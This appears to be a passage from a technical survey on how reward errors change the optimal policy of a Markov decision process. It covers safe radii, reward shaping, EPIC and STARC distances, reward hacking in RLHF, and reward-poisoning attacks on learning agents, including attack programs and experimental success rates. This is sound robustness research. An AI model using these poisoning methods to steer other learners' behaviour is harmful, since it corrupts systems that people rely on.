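In one example, a shop sells an item for $150. Demand in each period is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the shop can store three items, and the discount factor is 0.9. The manager estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that making a customer wait costs $100. Under these estimates, the optimal policy is to restock to three items whenever fewer than two are left. If only the ordering cost is wrong, this policy stays optimal as long as the true cost is between 46% below and 4% above the estimate. If only the waiting cost is wrong, the policy stays optimal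 as long as the true cost is no more than 3% below the estimate, and it can be any amount above it.

The optimal policy is most easily changed at the decision to order when one item is left, because skipping that order once would lose only $0.85. This loss shrinks by about $0.20 for each percentage point by which the true ordering cost exceeds its estimate, and by $0.30 for each point by which the true penalty falls below its estimate. Errors of 1.7% in both therefore reduce the loss to zero, which Tan and Hartman round to 2%.

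The tolerance drops to 0.9% if the error in the ordering cost can differ between stock levels. Skipping the order saves $40 now but adds $20.40 in expected discounted ordering costs later. A uniform error affects both amounts, so much of its effect cancels. If the cost is higher than expected at one stock level and lower at others, the effects add up. Tan and Hartman prove that letting errors vary by stock level never raises the tolerance.

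The effect is larger in the loop. If both rewards for staying share one error and both rewards for moving share another, always staying remains optimal for errors of up to 0.5. With separate errors in A and B, it remains optimal only for errors of up to 0.05. A designer who knows that errors have a common source can therefore rely on a larger radius than the one in the table.

Tan and Hartman also state that their lower figure covers errors that change from one period to the next. In their proof, they choose the worst error separately for each period and then treat it as constant, which doesn't work in general. Suppose a short route reaches a one-off reward of 1 after one step and a long route reaches it after two. With γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.9 and 0.81. A constant error scales both values equally, so the short route stays better unless the error reduces the reward to zero. But if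 the reward is 5.3% lower when the short route arrives and 5.3% higher one period later, the two routes tie. The safe radius therefore applies to a reward table that is wrong in the same way at every step.

The paper describes two related approaches. Hopp (1988) derived bounds on the changes in future values or rewards that would alter the decision at time 0, without requiring the rest of the policy to stay the same. White and El-Deib (1986) looked for every policy that is optimal for some possible values of the uncertain parameters. A manager can use the resulting set to see which policies could be optimal, but not to choose among them.

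In computer security, Huang and Zhu studied how false cost signals degrade what an agent learns (*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, 2019). The safe radius is the same for costs as for rewards.

### Guarantees for single states

The safe radius applies to the whole policy, so a near-tie between the best two actions in one state can make it tiny, even if the best action is clearly ahead in every other state. A state-by-state guarantee is more informative in such cases. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines a state's action gap as the difference in Q* between its best action and the runner-up. Its boundary-stability theorem shows that if no optimal action value changes by more than ε, the optimal action stays the same in every state whose action gap exceeds 2ε.

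The theorem holds because the best action's value can fall by at most ε and another action's value can rise by at most ε. The lemma behind the gap bounds extends this result from errors in action values to errors in rewards. If no reward is wrong by more than x, no optimal action value is wrong by more than x/(1 − γ), so the optimal action can change only in states where the gap is at most 2x/(1 − γ). This holds even if the optimal policy changes in other states.

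In Tan and Hartman's shop, the action gaps are $5.50 when a customer is waiting or the shelf is empty, $0.85 with one item left, and $34.50 with two. When the shop is full, only one action is available. Because the smallest gap is $0.85, the whole policy is guaranteed to stay optimal only if the error in the reward of each state and action is at most about $0.04. If the errors can reach $0.20, the gap must exceed $4 to guarantee that an action stays optimal, which holds at every stock level with a choice except when one item is left.

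The doubtful decision lies where the optimal action switches from ordering to not ordering because the action gap shrinks near such a switch. Pokou shows that if action values vary continuously from state to state, the action gap is zero on the boundaries between regions with different optimal actions. Small reward errors therefore tend to shift these boundaries without changing the optimal action in the interior of each region. In a problem with a continuous range of states and at least one such boundary, the safe radius of the whole policy is zero, so a guarantee can cover only states away from the boundaries.

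### Sign-preservation radii and the scale of rewards

Two papers from 2026 apply a similar measure to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward function to score well without doing what the designer intended. Both consider an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's actions are on average. In a common family of training methods, an update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A sign-preservation radius is the size of the smallest error that flips the advantage's sign.

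Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the radius for a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. They perturb the network's parameters and not the scores themselves. If only the weights of its final, linear layer can be wrong, the radius for answer j is

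Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖₂,

where Aⱼ is the answer's advantage over a group of answers to the same prompt, hⱼ is the list of features that the final layer uses to score it, and h̄ is the group's average list. This has the same form as the safe radius, with a lead in the numerator and its exposure to error in the denominator. Ono and colleagues treat a large radius as a sign that an update is trustworthy, and reduce the influence of answers with a small one.

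Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines the radius in terms of errors in the reward and interprets it differently. Her method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the disagreement among several value estimates and among simulated human raters. She reports a larger radius for PPO, a standard training algorithm, than for her method. She attributes this to PPO's sensitivity to large rewards and doesn't regard it as evidence of safer behaviour.

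Scale alone could produce such a result. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every gap and the safe radius by 10 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With Singha's settings, if both kinds of disagreement equalled 1 for every action, her method would divide all estimated values by 3, which would cut the radius to a third without changing the ranking of actions. Her evidence is also hard to interpret, because she writes in the same appendix that PPO's advantage changes sign under moderate perturbations while her method's advantage keeps its sign over a broader range. For the same action and kind of perturbation, that would give her method the larger radius.

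We can judge whether a safe radius of 0.5 is large or small only by comparing it with the errors we expect. Ono and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by setting their assumed error to a quantile of the radii in each batch of answers. If a reward model's final weights and all its scores were ten times larger, the radii and the assumed error would both grow tenfold, and each answer would keep the same influence.

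### What a changed policy costs

An error larger than the safe radius can change the optimal policy, but the new policy may be almost as good as the old one. Suppose the agent adopts a policy π̂ that is optimal for the wrong rewards, and no reward is wrong by more than x. Rearranging the return bound gives a limit on its true loss:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2x/(1 − γ).

In normalised return, the loss is at most 2x. The occupancy bound gives a more precise limit, x times the occupancy moved.

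The loss in the loop reaches the limit of 2x/(1 − γ) both when the error only draws the agent out of A and when it makes the agent move forever. With an error of 0.05, an agent that starts in A may move to B and stay there, which loses 1 out of a possible 10. With an error of 0.5, it may keep moving and lose all 10. At γ = 0.99, the loop's safe radius falls to 0.005, so a smaller error can change the policy, but moving to B and staying there still loses only 1, now out of a possible 100.

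Only 0.02 of occupancy moves in the rare state, so a reward error of 5 can lower the expected return by at most 0.1, and the agent loses exactly that much.

A small reward error can easily change which of two nearly tied actions looks better, but choosing the wrong one then loses little. Suppose the shop's manager plans with slightly wrong costs and stops ordering when one item is left. Each such decision loses $0.85, so the total discounted loss would be $8.50 even if the shop had one item left in every period. The optimal policy is worth between $723.50 and $928.50, depending on the initial stock, so the mistake loses less than 1.2% of that value.

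When reward errors are large, a near-tie in the written rewards does not guarantee that choosing the wrong action loses little, because the true rewards may be far apart. For example, in a single decision with γ = 0, the written rewards for two actions might be 10 and 9.98. If each reward is off by at most 0.02, choosing the first action loses at most 0.02. If the errors can reach 3, the true rewards may be 7 and 12.98, and the same choice loses 5.98.

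## Large reward changes that alter nothing

The lower bounds give how large a perturbation must be to change the optimal policy, but a much larger one may have no effect. For example, if every reward in the loop rises by a million, the agent still stays where it is. The size of the difference between two reward tables is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to whether they lead to different behaviour.

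### Scaling, shifts and shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which also preserves the ranking.

A constant shift is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learning agent extra guidance. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. In a reward table this becomes

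R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

A potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives the constant shift.

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every optimal action value in state s. To check this, put Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) into the Bellman optimality equation for the new rewards. The best value in each next state is lower by Φ(s′), so the right-hand side is

R′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [max Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)] = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

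The potentials of the next states cancel, so the equation holds. Since it has only one solution, these are the new action values. The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so every action-value gap is unchanged. The same calculation for a fixed policy shows that every policy's return falls by the expected potential of the starting state, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best.

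Φ can be arbitrarily large. In the loop, suppose A has a potential of 10 and B has a potential of 0. The reward is then 0 for staying in A, −10 for moving from A, 1 for staying in B and 9 for moving from B. Staying in B is still better than moving, because an agent that moves to A can then only earn 0 by staying or lose 10 by returning. Staying in B is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, the same gap of 1 as before. The largest change to any reward is 10, twenty times what an attacker needs to make moving optimal.

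Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward other than shaping changes the optimal policy for some transitions and some original rewards, so only shaping is safe when the designer knows nothing else about the MDP. In a particular MDP, other large changes can be harmless. Raising both rewards for staying in the loop by any amount keeps staying optimal, but lowering them far enough makes moving optimal. A shaping reward preserves the optimal policy whether it is added or subtracted.

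Shaping moves a reward table parallel to every policy's cone, so the table's distance to each cone stays the same, and so does the safe radius. The smallest Euclidean perturbation therefore contains no shaping, because an attacker could remove that part and get a smaller perturbation with the same effect. In the loop, the attacker has to change the difference between the total of the two rewards for staying and the total of the two rewards for moving. Shaping can't do this because it changes both totals by the same amount, whatever the potentials.

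When episodes can end, the guarantee also requires terminal states to have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent can end an episode in X for a reward of 1 or in Y for a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If Y has a potential of 2 and all other potentials are 0, ending in Y becomes worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because no later step subtracts the bonus. The optimal choice then changes from X to Y. The potentials of other states can change during training without breaking the guarantee.

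### Two changes of the same size

Ma and colleagues compared their attack on the loop with shaping that uses the optimal state values as potentials. Both states have a value of 10, so shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to every reward. This lowers the reward for staying to 0 and the reward for moving to −1. The attack also lowers the reward for staying to 0, but it raises the reward for moving to 1. Each perturbation changes four entries by 1, so they have the same size under all three norms. The agent still stays after shaping but moves after the attack.

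Shaping did affect how quickly the calculation converged. Ma and colleagues used value iteration, which starts with a guess of zero for every action value and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. With the shaped rewards, it converged after one step because the best value in each state was zero, as guessed. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial action values.

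Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that opposite rewards can also be close in a raw norm. If staying in the loop has reward 0.01 in one table and −0.01 in another, and moving has reward 0 in both, the tables differ by at most 0.02 but rank the policies in opposite orders. This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, because shrinking the rewards also shrinks the safe radius.

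### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes shaping and scale before comparing rewards. They wanted to judge a learned reward function without first training an agent on it. Their rewards may depend on the next state as well, and EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

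R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s, and the subtraction cancels the two. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts. EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − correlation)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

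With uniform draws, the loop's adjusted rewards are 0.5 for staying and −0.5 for moving. Ma and colleagues' shaping leaves these values unchanged, while their attack reverses the signs. The shaped reward is therefore at EPIC distance 0 from the original and the attacked reward is at distance 1, although both changes have the same raw size.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for R_B instead of R_A loses at most

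16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

under R_A, where D is the EPIC distance. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions. It also requires that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. The loop has eight combinations of state, action and next state, so uniform coverage gives K = 8. The bound is then 1,280 times ‖R_A‖₂D, while the loss can't exceed 10, so it is informative only for very small distances. There is no matching lower bound. If rewards depend only on states and the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return, however far apart the rewards are.

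Four of the loop's eight combinations are impossible, such as staying in A and arriving in B. EPIC includes them because they might be possible in another environment, but in this one they can make the distance too large or too small. If each reward in the shaped table (0, −10, 1 and 9) is the same whatever the next state, the table ranks all policies in the loop exactly as the original does. Yet its EPIC distance from the original is 0.68, close to the value for unrelated rewards. The opposite happens when the original and attacked rewards both gain a reward of 100 for staying and yet arriving in the other state, which the agent can never collect. The EPIC distance between them falls from 1 to 0.009, although the agent still loses everything by following the wrong rewards.

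*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) modifies EPIC to use the environment's transition probabilities. The resulting distance, DARD, relies less on impossible transitions, but Skalse and colleagues give a three-state example in which such transitions still make equivalent rewards look different.

### STARC and its two regret bounds

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that assume known transition probabilities, or at least the ability to sample from them. The first step removes shaping and any dependence on the next state that averages out. One way to do this is to choose a fixed policy π, with state values V^π, and replace each reward with

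R(s, a) − V^π(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

This is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage of the action under π. The second step divides the table of advantages by its size to remove scale, and the third measures the distance between the two reward functions' standardised tables. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Impossible transitions have no effect, so STARC gives the correct answer for both of the distorted examples above.

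The regret bounds concern an agent that switches from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the reward function R₂. Let d be the STARC distance between R₁ and R₂, and let the range be the difference between the highest and lowest returns under R₁. For every such switch,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × d,

and for at least one such switch,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range × d.

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen STARC metric, but not on the rewards. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is below 1, and the agent can reach every state. Both reward functions must also share transitions, a starting distribution and a discount factor. Any other distance with both kinds of bound differs from a STARC metric by at most constant factors.

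The upper bound comes from applying the previous section's loss bound, 2x/(1 − γ), to the standardised tables and then restoring the scale of R₁. If the second step divides by the range of returns and the third takes the largest difference between entries, the proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 in the loop. The next table uses this version. In every row, the original rewards are 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The loss is what an agent gives up under those rewards by following the policy that is optimal for the changed rewards.

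| Changed rewards (stay, move) | Largest change | Loss bound from it | EPIC | STARC | Loss bound from STARC | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (10, 0) | 9 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped (0, −1) | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked (0, 1) | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| Staying just ahead (0.51, 0.49) | 0.49 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving just ahead (0.49, 0.51) | 0.51 | 10.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |

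STARC is clearly better for the harmless changes, but in the last row the raw change gives the tighter bound. Between the last two rows, each reward shifts by 0.02, which raises EPIC from 0 to 1 and STARC from 0 to 0.1, the same distances as for the attacked rewards. The distances rise this much because dividing by size magnifies whatever difference remains. So a zero distance doesn't show that a policy is safe from further error. The table in which staying is just ahead has a safe radius of only 0.001.

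A positive STARC distance doesn't mean that the optimal policy has changed. Suppose a single decision offers three actions, with rewards of 10, 9 and 0 in one table and 10, 0 and 9 in another. The first action is best in both. But an agent that trains on the second table and improves by switching from the second action to the third loses 9 under the first table. STARC's lower bound covers such switches, which matter if training stops early. For an agent that always finds the optimal policy, the raw bounds and the exact formulas are a more direct way to determine how large a reward change must be to alter that policy.

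### Tests and later criticism

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions, measuring regret for optimal policies only. With Euclidean norms, the correlation between regret and distance was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. The choice of norm also mattered a great deal, as the correlation for EPIC's adjusted rewards fell to 0.052 with one combination of largest-entry norms.

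Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the ranking was correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that the original and shaped rewards were quite different.

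Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that EPIC and DARD also become inaccurate when the data contain few of the possible transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 combinations of start and end cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's adjustment to handle the missing transitions. They object to STARC because estimating V^π can take about as much computation as training an agent, which such distances are meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider the estimate easy to compute, because the policy π stays fixed and can be any policy.

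EPIC distance did not predict training results in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of methods that revise a reward function over several rounds. The rank correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward and the trained agent's score was −0.08 on robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on simulated-movement tasks. If the distance were a useful predictor, the correlation would have been clearly negative. EPIC may have failed here because it removes shaping, and shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from.

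Shaping also complicates planning for the worst case. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the agent picks the policy with the best return under the least favourable reward in a set, often all rewards within some distance of an estimate. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out that such a set contains many shaped copies of the same reward, and that a search with noisy estimates can waste steps moving among them. They keep one reward from each group of shaped copies and prove that every policy's worst-case return stays the same, provided that shaping preserves the returns as well as their order. They ensure this by giving the starting state a potential of zero.

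The paper's two-action example shows why the condition matters. Both actions lead to the same state, and each has an unknown reward between 0 and 1, so the worst case is 0 for either action. If we subtract the second reward from both and ignore later rewards, the second action always has a reward of 0, while the first has a reward between −1 and 1. A planner that maximizes the worst case therefore chooses the second action. Subtracting the first reward instead reverses the choice. If the potential were zero at the start, later rewards would have to offset the subtraction, and both actions would keep their worst case of 0.

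## When only some reward changes are allowed

Suppose an agent chooses once between two routes, and the reward for each is a weight times its length. If both routes are 3 km long, their rewards are always equal, so no weight makes the agent prefer one. If one is 3 km long and the other 3.1 km, an attacker who can change only the weight must lower it from 0 to −10 to make the shorter route's reward higher by 1. This changes the two rewards by 30 and 31. An attacker who could set each reward separately would need to change each by only 0.5.

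If every entry in the reward table can be changed freely, any deterministic policy can be made optimal. Restrictions on the rewards can increase the required change, as with the unequal routes, or can mean that no allowed change, however large, makes the target policy optimal, as with the equal routes.

### Two restrictions in the three examples

The principal in Zhang and Parkes's work adds rewards to states, which changes the reward of every action in a state by the same amount. In the loop, these additions raise the sum of the two rewards for moving and the sum of the two rewards for staying by the same amount, so the shortfall of 2 remains however large the additions are. In the fork, such additions work because the two actions lead to different states.

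An attacker may also want to leave unchanged every reward that the agent collects while following the target policy, so that the attacker no longer has to alter any rewards the agent receives once it has adopted that policy. Mohammadi and colleagues note that reward poisoning is still feasible for every target policy. The attacker can lower the rewards of all other actions as far as necessary. This restriction doubles the required change in the three examples.

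| Example | Any reward may change | Target's own rewards stay fixed | Same change for all actions in a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.5 | 1 | impossible |
| Fork | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rare state | 5 | 10 | impossible |

The table gives the largest single change at zero margin.

### Attackability in linear MDPs

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* combines fixed target rewards with shared features in linear MDPs, where a list of d numbers φ(s, a), the features, describes each state-action pair. The reward at step h of an episode is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·θₕ, and the next-state probabilities are also linear in the features. Action values are therefore linear in the features, so two actions with the same features always have the same value. A tabular MDP is the special case with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

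The agent learns over T episodes of H steps each, and the size of an attack is the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the rewards the agent receives. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall per episode tends to zero as T grows. The paper calls a problem attackable if, for any such learner, some attack of total size o(T) makes the agent follow the target policy in all but o(T) episodes, where o(T) means growth slower than T. A total size of √T would qualify, because it averages 0.01 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.001 over a million.

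To decide whether a problem is attackable, the paper solves a convex quadratic program. It looks for new weights θ′ that maximise ε subject to three conditions:

- Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every rival action a;
- φ(s, π†(s))·θ′ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ, so the target's own rewards stay the same;
- ‖θ′ₕ‖₂ ≤ √d at every step.

The first two conditions apply only in states that the target policy reaches at the given step. Q′ is the target policy's action value under the new weights, which makes the first condition linear. The limit on the weights is quadratic. In earlier sections the attacker chose the margin ε and minimised the change, whereas this program finds the largest margin, ε*. By Theorem 4.2, the problem is attackable exactly when ε* > 0.

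ε* can be negative when a rival action has the same features as a target action in another state. Suppose each episode is one decision, made in state X or state Y with equal probability. In X, the target action has a reward of 0.2 and its rival has a reward of 0.8. In Y, the only action has the same features as that rival, so its reward is also 0.8. The attacker must not change the reward in Y, so the rival's reward in X stays at 0.8 and ε* is −0.6.

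The target may still be reachable in a problem with ε* ≤ 0, which the paper calls intrinsically robust. In this example, an attacker can make the target action as good as its rival by raising the reward of 0.2 to 0.5 and lowering both rewards of 0.8 to 0.5, so no reward changes by more than 0.3. However, the attacker has to keep changing rewards by 0.3 in every episode, even after the agent has adopted the target, so the total perturbation grows in proportion to T. Intrinsic robustness therefore rules out an attack with a small total perturbation over a long training run, but gives little information about how large a single reward change must be.

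### The proof and its gaps

If ε* > 0, the attacker substitutes the new rewards whenever the agent departs from the target. Each departure then lowers the agent's expected return by at least ε*, so a no-regret learner departs only o(T) times. A larger ε* means fewer departures, so the attacker needs to change rewards less often.

This argument has a gap when a departure leads to a state that the target never visits. The program calculates the departure's value as if the agent resumed the target's actions there, but no condition makes those actions the best. The attacker can't lower the reward of another action in that state if it shares features with a highly rewarded target action elsewhere, so the departure may be worth more than the program calculates. Banihashem and colleagues' program avoids the problem by giving each unvisited state a value at least as high as that of every action in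 it.

For ε* < 0, the proof needs only one no-regret learner that no small attack can steer. The paper uses LSVI-UCB, which fits linear action values to past data and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. If a small attack succeeded, nearly all the data on target actions would be unaltered. The paper argues that the learner's fitted weights would then yield a solution with ε ≥ 0, which contradicts ε* < 0.

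The introduction calls this learner "vanilla" LSVI-UCB, but the proof modifies it. The penalty on large weights, normally fixed at 1, grows with the square root of the number of episodes to keep the length of the weight vector below 1/(2S), where S is the number of states. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, such weights can't represent an action value above 1/(2S). But the proof also requires the learner's estimates of the target's values to become accurate, so as written it covers only problems in which those values are tiny. At ε* = 0, which is the case for the two equal routes, the argument covers only attackers who use linear rewards of the kind in the program.

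The paper also presents an attack for someone who knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. For about the first √T episodes, the attacker feeds the agent rewards that steer it towards the target and records the original rewards. The attacker then estimates the target's action values and solves a second program for penalties on the other actions. The total cost grows roughly as T^(3/4) under several conditions, including a limit on the learner's regret after the switch. If either program fails, the algorithm labels the problem non-attackable, although the paper notes that a different attack might still succeed.

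### Experiments with learned features

Few realistic tasks are linear, so the experiments used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features under which a task is approximately linear. Training is random and produces different features each time, so the same simulated robot can be attackable under one set of features and robust under another. The experimenters repeated the training, with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until they had 100 attackable sets and 100 robust sets for every task. They then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes on each set.

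They tested each prediction by checking whether the attacker's total cost stayed below a straight line fitted to the first 500 episodes and whether the agent showed the attacker's intended behaviour. The table gives the share of cases that matched the prediction.

| Task and attacker's goal | Attackable: cost slows | Attackable: goal reached | Robust: cost doesn't slow | Robust: goal not reached |
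|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar, climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum, hold at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake, miss the original goal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The results for attackable cases are good evidence that the attack works. The results for robust cases are weaker evidence of robustness, because the attacker used the program's solution, which by construction doesn't make the target the best policy when ε* ≤ 0. Its failure doesn't rule out another attack that uses small reward changes. The labels also don't describe the tasks themselves, since Half-Cheetah was labeled both attackable and robust, and the paper offers no guarantee for the original, nonlinear environments.

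A further test added noise to the reward weights of random linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions, ten features and ten steps. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, the label stayed the same in at least 98% of cases. When ε* was closer to zero, agreement fell from 94% at a noise level of 0.05 to 60% at 0.2. Noise in the transitions never changed a label, but even a little noise in the features often did. This is a concern for the main experiments because their features are estimates.

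### The link to the gap-based threshold

For tabular problems, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* relates ε* to a threshold that Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues derived in 2020 for learning agents. Suppose no reward may change by more than b, and let g be the largest Q* gap between a rival and the target's action in the states the target visits. With this limit in place of the one on the weights, the paper states that

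ε* = 2(b − b₀)/(1 + γ), where b₀ = ½(1 + γ)g.

b₀ is Ma and colleagues' upper bound on the smallest change at zero margin, except that b₀ is restricted to visited states. Solving their bound for the margin gives the same formula. An attacker can therefore always achieve this margin when every reward may change and g covers all states, but a better attack may achieve a larger one.

The paper's proof instead shows that ε can be at most 2b/(1 − γ) − g, then states the smaller value above as an equality. An upper limit on ε doesn't show that any particular margin is achievable. The proof also uses discounted Q-learning, although the theorem concerns episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. And it assumes the attacker can raise the target's own action values, which the program holds fixed.

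The loop shows that the last assumption matters. With g = 1 and b₀ = 0.95, the formula gives a maximum margin of about 0.03 for b = 0.98, which is wrong whether or not the rewards for moving can change. If they must stay at 0, the attacker can lower the rewards for staying only to 0.02, so staying remains better by 0.02. If all four rewards may change, the attacker can achieve a margin of 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96.

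### A controller with a quadratic loss

Restrictions can also come from the kind of reward function that a learner is able to fit. Ma and colleagues attacked a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for continuous states and actions. The next state is As + Ba plus random noise, and the controller minimises a loss, the negative of the reward, of the form

L(s, a) = ½sᵀQs + qᵀs + aᵀRa + c.

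Here Q and R are matrices, not action values and rewards. Q can't make the quadratic term negative, and R adds a positive penalty to every nonzero action. The optimal policy always has the form a = Ks + k, so no loss of this kind can make a nonlinear policy optimal.

Some linear policies are also unreachable. Take a one-dimensional system in which the next state is s + a. The optimal policy is a = Ks + k with K = −γX/(R + γX), where X ≥ 0 measures how steeply the future loss rises with distance, so K must be greater than −1 and at most 0. With K = −0.5 and k = 0, the controller halves its distance from zero at each step. No permitted loss makes it overshoot zero, as it would with K = −1.5, or move away from zero, as it would with K = 0.5. The constant k can take any value. Ma and colleagues ensure that their target is reachable by first choosing a permitted loss and then using its optimal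 policy as the target.

The learner estimates A and B from a data set and fits the loss to the recorded rewards, subject to the conditions on Q and R. The attacker's problem is hard to solve because it contains this fitting problem. Ma and colleagues replace it with a stricter, convex problem. They drop the conditions from the learner's fit, so that linear equations describe the result, and require the attacker to choose rewards for which the fitted Q and R meet the conditions anyway. The control equations are linear too, because the target K and k are fixed. Any solution also works against the original learner, because a best fit that meets the conditions is still the best fit when they are imposed. The attack may be larger than necessary, since the stricter problem excludes rewards for which the conditions would change the fit.

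Their experiment simulates a vehicle with a two-dimensional position and velocity, which the controller steers by applying a force. The original loss draws the vehicle to (0, 0), and the attacker wants it to stop near (0, 1). The data set contains 400 steps with random forces. After the attack, the learned policy matched the target policy to every printed digit. K hardly changed, while k went from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35).

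The change had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, so the root-mean-square change per reward was less than 0.04. When Ma and colleagues instead minimised the sum of the absolute changes, they altered only 10 of the 400 rewards, by a total of 5.44, compared with 2,088.57 for the summed absolute values of the original rewards. The controller fits one loss function to all the records, so ten altered rewards can change its estimate of the loss everywhere. A restricted reward family can therefore make some target policies impossible to achieve while others remain achievable with very small attacks.

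### Influence through a second agent

The attacker in Mohammadi and colleagues' two-agent problem can't always succeed either. In the example from the section on gap bounds, the learner earns 1 for matching the second agent's action and r for abstaining. The attacker can make the learner abstain only if r is at least 0.5, or at least 0.5 + ε if abstaining must be better by a margin of ε.

Deciding whether a target is feasible is NP-hard in general. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, as a two-agent problem. The second agent's policy affects both the learner's immediate reward and the share of time the learner spends in each state. The learner's return depends on the product of the two, so the constraints are no longer linear, as they were for reward changes.

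The problem becomes tractable when the second agent affects only rewards, and the target visits every state. As before, χ is a rival action's advantage over the target's action, margin included, under the second agent's default policy. Now suppose the second agent adopts the policy that maximises the target's smallest lead in return over its neighbour policies. Let χ* be the target's lead over the same rival in that case, less the required margin and converted to action values in the same way as χ. If the target achieves the required margin under this policy, the attack is feasible and

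cost ≤ 2S^(1/p) max χ/(χ + χ*).

In each state, the size of the change to the second agent's policy is the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities. A p-norm combines these sums across the S states.

With r = 0.8 and no margin, χ is 0.2 for the action that matches the default. The attacker's best policy plays both actions equally often, so χ* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the upper bound is 2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.8. The lower bound from the earlier section is 0.1. The actual minimum is 0.4, because the second agent must shift a fifth of its probability from one action to the other. An attacker can reach it by following the even mixture 40% of the time and the default otherwise. The upper bound is twice as large because it also covers policies that share no actions, while these two overlap by half.

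When the second agent also affects transitions, Mohammadi and colleagues search in small steps. At each step, they fix the share of time spent in each state, solve a convex problem for a slightly different policy, and recalculate the shares. In their navigation and inventory tests, the cost of the attack rose as they reduced the attacker's influence over the second agent, and when that influence was too small, the search found no solution. Similarly, in the abstaining example, an attacker who controls less than a fifth of the second agent's behaviour can't make the learner abstain.

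### Changing transitions instead of rewards

Some of the attackers Rakhsha and colleagues study can also change the transitions, which determine where actions lead. Changing rewards and transitions together can always force the target policy, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that changing only the transitions may not be enough.

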